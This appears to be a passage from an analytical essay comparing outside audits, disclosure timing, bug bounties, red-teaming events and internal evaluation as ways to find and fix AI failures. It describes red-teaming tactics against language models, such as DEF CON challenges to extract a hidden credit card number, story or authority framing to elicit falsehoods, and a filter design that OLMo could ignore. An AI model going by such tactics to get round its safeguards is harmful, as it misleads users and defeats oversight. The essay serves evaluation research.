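Even if the audit caused the improvements, public naming may not have been the reason. IBM's new version came out only two weeks after the newspaper article, so the company had probably started work after the private notice. But IBM also knew that publication was coming, and the study can't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the coming publication. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, cites the follow-up as showing that public evaluations "can prompt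 meaningful changes", which is a fair reading if "can" means only that such changes are possible.

Amazon later provided something like a second trial. The follow-up named it in January 2019, and by that October its product had almost no gap on the same task. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, found this by testing Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that had not been through a public audit, on 1,600 photos of 80 celebrities. They measured the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups:

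| | Gap in recognising gender | Gap in estimating age |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

These photos were different from the parliamentary portraits, so Microsoft's good result suggests that it had fixed more than the original examples. Clarifai's 19-point gap shows that the new photos were hard enough to reveal a problem. The change of photos rules out an exact before-and-after comparison for Amazon, but the difference is very large.

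The age results suggest that the companies fixed only the task the auditors had tested. Raji and colleagues raise the possibility that public audits give companies a reason to fix only what the audit measures. But they had no earlier age results for comparison, so Microsoft and Amazon might have already narrowed a larger gap. The groups also differed in average age, with lighter-skinned women at 32 and darker-skinned women at 37, which could affect how hard their ages were to guess.

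### Later tests with new faces

Later studies found the same weakness. *Two-Face* (2021) tested Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on ordinary and digitally altered photos. Microsoft's product was the most accurate overall, but all its lowest scores were for Black women.

Jaiswal and colleagues tested the same three companies' products on photos of 6,579 cricketers. Each product recognised at least 98.8% of the men. For women from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, Microsoft's accuracy was 88%, Amazon's 82% and Face++'s 61%. Face++'s 39% error rate for these women was higher than its 34.5% error rate for darker-skinned women in 2017. Face++ was 99% accurate on the celebrity photos from *Saving Face*, which anyone can download.

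This doesn't prove that Face++ had undone its repair, because most of these women were South Asian rather than African, and the researchers had cropped the photos to a small size. The company may have fixed the problem only for faces like those in the first audit. Either way, the high score on celebrities would have badly misled a customer in India about the product.

Tests of other tasks gave mixed results. In 2019 the American standards institute NIST tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. But *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found that Amazon's and Face++'s products were over 97% accurate at matching and identifying faces, which left few errors to compare between groups.

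The weakness also persists in free software. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on two sets of AI-generated faces. On one set, InsightFace correctly classified 39.5% of Black women and DeepFace 32.5%, while FairFace was correct at least 95.5% of the time for women of every racial group. The problem can therefore be fixed, but not every developer has fixed it after eight years of publicity.

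Some companies chose to withdraw instead. IBM removed face analysis from its public product in September 2019 and left the facial recognition market in June 2020, during widespread protests over racial equality. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year. Withdrawing a product can be better than fixing it if the task is harmful. Raji and colleagues argue that software that sorts people into two genders can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed. But limiting access can hide a problem. After the follow-up, Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall, which made it harder to audit, though paying customers could still use it.

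### Whether disclosure speeds up software patches

Five companies are too few to measure how much publicity speeds up repairs. Security researchers have far more cases, because public databases record when people disclosed software vulnerabilities and when vendors patched them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

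Suppose vendors have a 1% chance each day of patching a secret vulnerability. Half of these vulnerabilities will have a patch by day 69. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, half will have one by day 28.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, re-analysed the team's data for 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner than publicly disclosed ones, perhaps because finders kept the most dangerous flaws private and vendors dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post estimated that patches took 35% longer when the report stayed private. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones.

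These estimates deserve little weight. The author described part of the calculation as hand waving and the model's fit as very poor. The direction of the result also seems wrong, because in the type of statistical model the post used, a positive number for private reports would normally mean that patches came sooner, not later. The post is more useful as a warning that a simple comparison of public and private reports can mislead.

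The finding also depends on conditions that often don't hold for AI models. Developers often can't fix wrong answers one at a time, and publicizing a failure can't get it fixed if nobody knows how to fix it.

It is also harder to tell when a model has been fully repaired. A software patch has a release date, and a tester can check whether the old attack still works. But a developer may change a model without announcing it, and the error may become rarer without disappearing. Researchers who wanted to repeat the patch study with models that give wrong drug doses would have to decide whether a fall in the error rate from 30% to 2% counts as a repair.

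Pressure to prevent attacks may also be missing. Once a software vulnerability is public, customers fear break-ins and press the vendor for a patch. An error in a methotrexate leaflet doesn't help anyone break into a hospital's systems, so the AI developer mostly faces embarrassment and possible legal claims.

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, whereas a software patch helps only customers who install it. Developers can't do this for models that people download and run themselves.

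### Flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol

Some AI products have flaws that vendors can patch in the ordinary way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let AI assistants use other software, for example to open files. An independent foundation now runs it. Many companies have written programs that connect their systems to AI assistants through MCP.

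In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security told Newsweek that it had found dozens of vulnerabilities in such programs. The firm said that the five it had publicly identified all had fixes, but many it had reported privately still had none (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*).

One of the flaws was in a program from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It let the researchers get past some security checks and carry out unauthorised actions in a test account. AWS confirmed the flaw on 27 October, told customers to upgrade and thanked the researcher who reported it. Noa Hen, one of the firm's founders, said the problems mostly came from how developers used MCP, not from the protocol itself.

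The difference between the public and private reports could mean that publicity leads to fixes, or that fixes lead to publication. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so public flaws would have fixes even if publicity had no effect. The private reports may also be newer or concern smaller vendors. Telling these explanations apart would require the date of each report, publication and fix, which the article doesn't give.

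Almost all of the account comes from Alt Security, which benefits if companies worry about these flaws. AWS's bulletin supports one finding, but Newsweek did not say how many flaws remain unfixed or name the vendors responsible. The backlog is still plausible, because the researchers used an AI tool to finish the faster part of their search in only three days, and Hen said businesses that receive so many warnings "can't fix it all". Publishing every report might get some flaws fixed sooner, but other repairs would then have to wait.

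### When to publish

People who favour publishing flaws early argue that companies delay repairs because others bear much of the harm. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. In the model, the vendor typically releases the patch later than is best for society, and a shorter period of secrecy makes it release the patch sooner. Publication also warns users, who can protect themselves before any repair exists.

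The main argument for delaying disclosure is that attackers can read the same report. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) therefore set out to measure how disclosure affects attackers as well as vendors in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*. Another argument is that a rushed company may choose a narrow filter over a better repair that takes longer.

Which side is right depends on the flaw. Suppose ordinary use of a product causes h harms a day, and a warning would let users avoid a share w of them. Publication also lets attackers cause a extra harms a day. If the repair takes D₁ days in private and D₂ days after publication, the total harm before the repair is:

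kept private: h × D₁

published at once: (h × (1 − w) + a) × D₂

Suppose the methotrexate error causes one harm a day, a warning prevents 30% of these harms, and publication cuts the repair time from 60 days to 30. Attackers gain nothing from the error, so a is zero. Secrecy leads to 60 harms and publication to 21. If publication did not speed up the repair, it would still reduce the number of harms to 42.

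Now suppose the flaw lets attackers hijack an AI agent, and publication leads to five extra attacks a day. With the other figures unchanged, publishing at once leads to 171 harms instead of 60. It becomes the more harmful choice above 1.3 extra attacks a day. Finders can rarely estimate the number of extra attacks well, but they can usually tell whether attackers would want to use the flaw.

AI tools strengthen both the argument for delaying publication of a report and the argument for publishing it sooner. Attackers can use these tools to turn a published report into a working attack more quickly. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that hackers had been using an AI-powered tool called ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August. But if one firm can find dozens of flaws with an AI tool, attackers can probably find some of the same flaws without reading its report, so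 each week of secrecy protects users less than it once did.

The Gender Shades researchers gave the companies 52 days' private notice, then published four and a half months before Microsoft and Face++ released their new versions. Waiting would not have protected anyone from attackers, and other businesses would have kept building on products that misclassified about a fifth to a third of darker-skinned women. The researchers also kept their set of portraits private until after the follow-up test, although the paper explained how to rebuild it. Someone reporting an AI's medical error could similarly publish the finding with a few sample prompts and keep the rest for a re-test.

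## Outside discovery compared with internal evaluation

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved their products after an outside audit, but they might have prevented more harm by putting the same effort into their own tests. A fair comparison of outside audits and internal tests therefore has to be based on how much harm each prevents for the same money and staff time.

The number of flaws found doesn't show whether internal testing or a reporting channel prevents more harm. Suppose a company has $100,000 to spend on one of them. With internal testing, it finds and repairs 40 flaws before release, each of which would have harmed two people, so it prevents 80 harms. With a reporting channel, it learns of ten flaws after release. Each would harm 20 people, but five of them are harmed before the company repairs the flaw, so the channel prevents 150 harms. The channel costs four times as much per flaw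 but prevents nearly twice as much harm. If the company would soon have found half of those ten flaws itself, however, the channel prevents only 75 additional harms.

Atefi and colleagues similarly argue that a report of a browser security flaw has little value if the company's own staff would have found the flaw before any attacker did, or if no attacker would have found it.

The table compares four ways a company can learn about flaws. *Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and the error rate is the share of claimed flaws that are not real.

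| | Internal evaluation | Unplanned discovery | Formal open channel | Contracted outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and after release | Nearly always after release | Usually after release | Either, on agreed dates |
| Access | Potentially everything, including weights, logs and training data | The product and its published outputs | The same, plus anything the developer chooses to share | Whatever the contract or law provides |
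| Breadth | Limited by what staff and hired experts think to test | Very wide but patchy | Wide, but skewed towards flaws that earn rewards | Narrow but thorough |
| Independence | Low | High | Finders are independent, but the developer judges their reports | Depends on who pays and who may publish |
| Error rate | Rarely published | Unknown, because nobody counts mistaken complaints | Often high (at curl, 84% to 97% of reports) | Rarely published |

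### What Chrome and Firefox paid for flaws

The best-known cost comparison comes from web browsers. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined about three years of bug bounties for Chrome and Firefox:

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total paid | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average payment | $1,158 | $3,000 |
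| Share of patched vulnerabilities in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that researchers found the Chrome and Firefox bounties compared well with hiring full-time security staff. Chrome's bounty cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while a browser developer on a $100,000 salary would cost about $500 a day with overheads. Google paid 371 bounties for versions of Chrome in general use, totaling about $400,000. Its most productive internal researcher found 263 vulnerabilities.

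On those figures, Chrome's 371 bounties cost roughly $1,080 per flaw. If the internal researcher cost $150,000 a year and took three years to find the 263 vulnerabilities, each cost about $1,710. An employee at the same salary who found only 50 in that time would have cost $9,000 per flaw. Chrome's bounties therefore cost less per flaw than even Google's best researcher, but Firefox's flat rate of $3,000 was higher.

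The payments leave out triage, which took 25 hours per real flaw in the earlier curl example. At $75 an hour, that would add about $1,880 to each Chrome bounty, for a total of nearly $3,000, well above the cost of Google's best researcher. Chrome's real triage costs may have been much lower, especially before people could generate reports with AI. But the example shows that a bounty's advantage can depend on the quality of the reports. In March 2026, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced that a Firefox report must now include a simple, reproducible test case to earn a reward, so that staff spend less time on theoretical problems.

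Bounties also look cheap because the company pays only for successes, which leaves much of the searching unpaid. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who received a reward received only one, and that hunting for bounties rarely paid as well as a full-time job.

Cost per flaw also doesn't account for how dangerous each flaw is. Atefi and colleagues compared the reports with flaws that attackers had actually used, 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. All 37 Chromium flaws affected versions in general use, and outsiders reported flaws in those versions more often than Google's staff did. The staff's work on development versions was still useful, because attackers can't use flaws that staff remove before release.

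By other measures, outsiders' reports did not closely match what attackers exploited. In Chromium, attackers most often exploited a kind of memory error that ranked first in Google's internal reports but second in outside ones. In Firefox, they most often exploited a component called XPConnect, which outsiders rarely reported on. Because there were so few exploited flaws, these patterns could be partly due to chance.

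The browser studies support paying for outside reports alongside internal work, but they are weaker evidence about AI because a chatbot's wrong answers are often harder to confirm and repair. According to SecurityWeek, Finifter and colleagues warned that the costs and benefits could differ for other software and that bounties work best for well-known products.

### The hackers at DEF CON

Outsiders tested language models at two public events at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. At the August 2023 event, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a law.

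The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these as successes, and the organisers accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides give 45%, perhaps because some submissions never got a grade.) The organisers accepted 58 of the three winners' 72 submissions, or 81%, which suggests that skilled testers create less triage work.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for false statements of law. Participants tried to cause failures and submitted only conversations in which they believed they had succeeded, so these figures are not the models' error rates.

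The event also did little to test expert knowledge. In the legal challenge, judges had to be able to verify the falsehood on Wikipedia, so a subtle misreading of a court decision might not have counted. Interest was also uneven. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations and the legal challenge drew 435, while only 191 conversations dealt with whether a model treated similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently.

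OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) summarises the organisers' later report, which included a finding useful to developers that the most successful tactics were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People got false answers by asking for a story or by sounding like an authority on the subject, which a user with no bad intentions could easily do. But it is hard to draw conclusions about any one product, because the data did not identify which company's model had produced each answer, and some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others had supplied systems with extra safeguards.

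The 2024 event covered a single system, and its organisers asked for more evidence. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. A flaw meant behaviour that contradicted the *model card*, a document describing what the system was for and how well it worked. Participants sent in 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a possible $10,000.

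Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they gave one example of a known weakness instead of evidence of a pattern. To keep participants engaged, the organisers began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic failures. Participants then submitted large numbers of single jailbreaks, so the organisers stopped paying for those at the end of the first day. The change frustrated one security engineer, who nevertheless learned to show broader failures and earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid.

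The platform recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide their failed attempts. Spot checks still found several reports whose claims did not match the data.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card seemed to allow this use, but a document participants had not seen ruled it out. The organisers changed the card. McGregor and colleagues write that this substantially reduces the chance of responsible users repeating incidents such as lawyers filing invented cases. They did not measure this effect, and their claim seems optimistic. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer involved in one such incident, thought ChatGPT was a search engine, and someone with that belief is unlikely to read a model card.

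While processing the outsiders' reports, the organisers also found a mistake of their own. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, rather than simply refusing. OLMo could ignore that instruction. Participants could see the harmful answers but not the setting that allowed them, so finding the cause took both their tests and the organisers' access.

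In *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the event's focus on process and rigour "a step in the right direction". This is a fair judgement of the method, but neither event gave the developers' own staff the same tasks and hours, so neither can show whether outsiders found more per dollar. The prize money is also a poor measure of the cost, because the 2024 event needed researchers, lawyers, security staff and volunteers to help people write reports and to judge those reports.

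### Bringing the experts inside

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly compared a developer's staff with outsiders by giving both groups the same AI system and the same budget. The closest case is probably ChatGPT's health advice, which both OpenAI's physicians and outside researchers have tested, though in different ways.

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. The benchmark contains 5,000 realistic conversations, some written by people trying to make models fail and others generated by AI. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the tested model replies to the user's last message, and a grader checks the reply against criteria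 that physicians wrote for that conversation. The benchmark has 48,562 criteria in total, about ten per conversation.

Each criterion carries points, which are negative for bad content. The score is the number of points the reply earns divided by the most it could earn. Suppose a HealthBench conversation asked for the pharmacist's methotrexate leaflet, with these invented criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Leaflet says "once a week" | Leaflet says "once a day" |
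|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uses plain language | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells the patient to report a fever or sore throat | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Warns about alcohol | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains whom to call with questions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 20 | 100% | 100% |

The dangerous leaflet gets full marks because no one wrote a criterion about the schedule. If a physician added one that took off ten points for a wrong schedule, the leaflet would score 50%. That would lower the average across 5,000 conversations by only 0.01 percentage points, so a developer watching the overall score would miss the error.

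The ChatGPT Health study shows how an average can hide a failure. On the basic versions of the study's 60 cases, ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer 80.0% of the time, while the six general models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested averaged 81.8%. But only ChatGPT Health failed to send the asthma patient with clinical findings to the emergency department.

HealthBench can also miss rare errors. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies has a 5% chance of appearing in a set of 5,000. The model writes only one reply per conversation, so the test can't show what happens if the patient misunderstands that reply. Grading the reply wouldn't reveal a fault in another part of the product either, such as the unreliable suicide-helpline banner that researchers at Mount Sinai found in ChatGPT Health.

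The grader is an AI model, GPT-4.1, which agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That is a reasonable standard, but physicians can disagree a lot. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician re-examine 15 difficult answers from their study. The physician agreed with at least one AI judge about what each answer recommended, but thought the benchmark's accepted level of care was right in only six cases.

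HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' tasks that OpenAI released in April 2026, addresses part of this problem by including more attempts to cause failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the benchmark's examples come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, compared with 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and internet access.

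Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI also had physicians try it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work. The physicians rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. The other 0.4% is about 28 answers, or about 4,000 per million at the same rate. The physicians may have missed some errors, and the ratings don't show how serious the ones they caught were.

By June 2026, physicians working with OpenAI had reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers, far more than any outside group described here. Expert reviewers can catch errors before patients see the answers, and for common medical questions this review is probably a better use of money than waiting for reports.

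OpenAI's testing with physicians is still internal evaluation, because OpenAI chooses which products to test and what to publish. The physicians can't anticipate every use. OpenAI's network has more than 260 physicians, while an American Medical Association survey found that 72% of American doctors now use AI in their practice, The Decoder reported. Those doctors will ask about drugs, local rules and unusual combinations of illnesses that no one thought to include in a benchmark. Their reports could become new test cases, so a reporting channel would also improve the internal tests.

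### What outsiders can't see

An outsider who finds a wrong answer usually can't tell how common it is, though the developer's logs could help estimate this. OpenAI runs automated monitors on health conversations in ChatGPT and reported that the share of answers with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It did not publish the rate itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell from something like 10% to 2.9%, which would still be a serious problem, or from 0.1% to 0.03%. They also can't check how many errors the monitors miss.

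Outside experts often can't trace an error to its source because they don't have the training data. Bryan Moore could not count how often "basilar ganglia" appears in the reports used to train Med-Gemini, but Google could. The data would also show whether a model had been trained on the questions in a public test such as HealthBench Professional.

With a model's weights, a tester can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer and keep changing the prompt until the model fails. This kind of search can produce many leads for people to investigate, but McGregor and colleagues report that the DEF CON participants lacked the tools for it. An outsider with only a chat window has to guess which changes to try.

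A contracted audit can provide some of this access without making it public. An auditor could draw 2,000 leaflets at random from the hospital chatbot's logs and have pharmacists check them. If six had the wrong schedule, the estimated error rate would be 0.3%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1% to 0.7%. The auditor can also agree in advance to repeat the check after a repair, and examine important features that are too dull to attract bounty hunters.

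*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) notes that legal concerns and the need to protect intellectual property can make outside testing impractical. A confidentiality agreement can reduce these concerns, but it may stop the auditor from publishing the results. An auditor who wants more work from the same company also has a reason to be lenient. Paying auditors from a common fund, or letting a regulator choose them, would weaken that incentive.

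Hired testers also make mistakes, as Irregular did when it accidentally gave models internet access during tests. Too little public data exists on contracted AI audits to say how many flaws they find per dollar.

### The arguments over formal channels

The main argument for a formal channel is that it would collect findings people have already made. The pharmacist noticed the wrong dose during normal work, so the developer would pay only to handle the report, not to find the error. Without a channel, the pharmacist might correct the leaflet and tell nobody. Longpre and colleagues add that a single report can reach several developers if their systems share the flaw, whereas one company's internal tests would not alert the others.

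Some important failures become public without a formal reporting channel. Users exposed ChatGPT's flattery on social media within days, and Twitter's users did the same with its image cropping. A formal channel adds the most for failures that are unlikely to spread this way, such as a wrong dose in a leaflet.

Critics of channels also point out that most reports arrive after release, when the harm may already have happened. Internal testing can prevent the first injury, which is a good reason to do it first, but not to ignore people who find what it missed. Companies can also invite outsiders in earlier. Atefi and colleagues counted 1,297 outside reporters who found flaws in versions of Chromium in general use, but only 198 who found them in development versions. They recommend rewarding early finds more. In Chromium, flaws in development versions took an average of 12 days to fix, compared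 with 81 days for flaws in versions in general use, although Firefox fixed its development flaws more slowly.

A more practical objection is that the people who triage reports could be testing the product instead. At DEF CON, McGregor and colleagues compared judging each report to a small scientific review. They recommend quick checks before full ones, and a reputation system that filters out people with poor records. Both would save time, but a strict filter could also exclude the pharmacist, who has never reported anything before.

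They have a better reply for specialist subjects, where they suggest that a company that can't judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting it. By this reasoning, a company that sells a chatbot for writing medical leaflets should expect to pay someone who can check the leaflets, as part of the cost of offering the product. A company that finds triage too expensive may be selling a product it can't supervise.

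Companies might also test less if outsiders will do it for nothing. This is plausible, particularly for a small company in a hurry, but there is little evidence either way. Google and Mozilla did not stop testing after they introduced bounties. Internal reports made up 52% of valid reports on Chromium and 70% on Firefox. They might have tested more without the bounties, and other companies may care less about security. A regulator or large customer could guard against this by asking for the results of internal tests before release, whether or not the company has a reporting channel.

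The objection that relying on unpaid experts is unfair is harder to dismiss. Payments at DEF CON in 2024 averaged about $15 per participant for a two-day event, and most of the money went to a few people. If the pharmacist spends an hour of paid work time reporting the error, the hospital is in effect subsidising the developer. A short form takes little time for someone who notices one error. But a developer that asks the same person to run more tests or explain the right dose to its engineers is asking for consulting work and should pay for it. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research that bounties often cost companies less than internal security work. Some of that saving may come from the unpaid time of people who found nothing or reported a flaw that someone else had already reported.

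### Two studies that could settle more of this

A company with 12 AI products, for example, could open a reporting channel for three of them each quarter, in random order, and give the products still waiting the same amount of money for extra internal testing. Researchers could then compare the two groups over the same months, to account for improvements the models would have made anyway. If serious errors fell from 100 to 60 per 100,000 answers in products with a channel, and from 100 to 80 in the others, the channel's advantage over extra internal testing would be 20 errors per 100,000 answers, rather than the full drop of 40.

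The company would have to measure errors the same way in both groups without using the reports, because opening a channel would by itself increase the number of reports. Experts could check random samples of answers without knowing which products had a channel. For errors this rare, they would need to check about 350,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 80 errors per 100,000 answers from a rate of 100. The total of about 700,000 is as many as OpenAI's physicians have reviewed so far. An automated monitor could reduce this work by selecting suspicious answers for experts to check, as long as they also checked some that it had not flagged.

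Products that share a model would cause another difficulty. If a report about one product led the company to retrain the model, the other products would improve too, and the channel would look less useful than it was. The company could partly avoid this by choosing products with different models, or by treating products that share a model as one.

The second study would hide known flaws in a copy of an AI system that no patient or customer uses. Someone outside the competing teams might alter the copy so that it gives the wrong schedule for certain weekly drugs, cites a repealed law or lets a web page hijack it. Internal testers, outsiders using a paid channel, and contracted auditors with access to logs and weights would then search separate copies on equal budgets that included triage time. A fourth group, made up of ordinary professionals, could use the system for their normal tasks on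 invented cases, to imitate unplanned discovery.

Because the researchers would know how many flaws were planted, they wouldn't need to estimate the total by capture-recapture. They could count each group's real finds and false alarms, and see which flaws only one group found. Before the search began, independent experts would rate how much harm each flaw could do, so that ten trivial finds would not outweigh one that could lead to a fatal dose. If a group found half of 60 planted flaws, the margin of error on its detection rate would be about 13 percentage points, so researchers would need to repeat the exercise with several systems to detect modest differences.

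Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and people who know they are in a test will probably look more carefully than a busy nurse. The experiment would measure discovery well but provide little evidence on whether companies fix what people report. Introducing channels at staggered times would measure repair too, but it would take longer and need a company willing to publish the result even if its channel made no difference.
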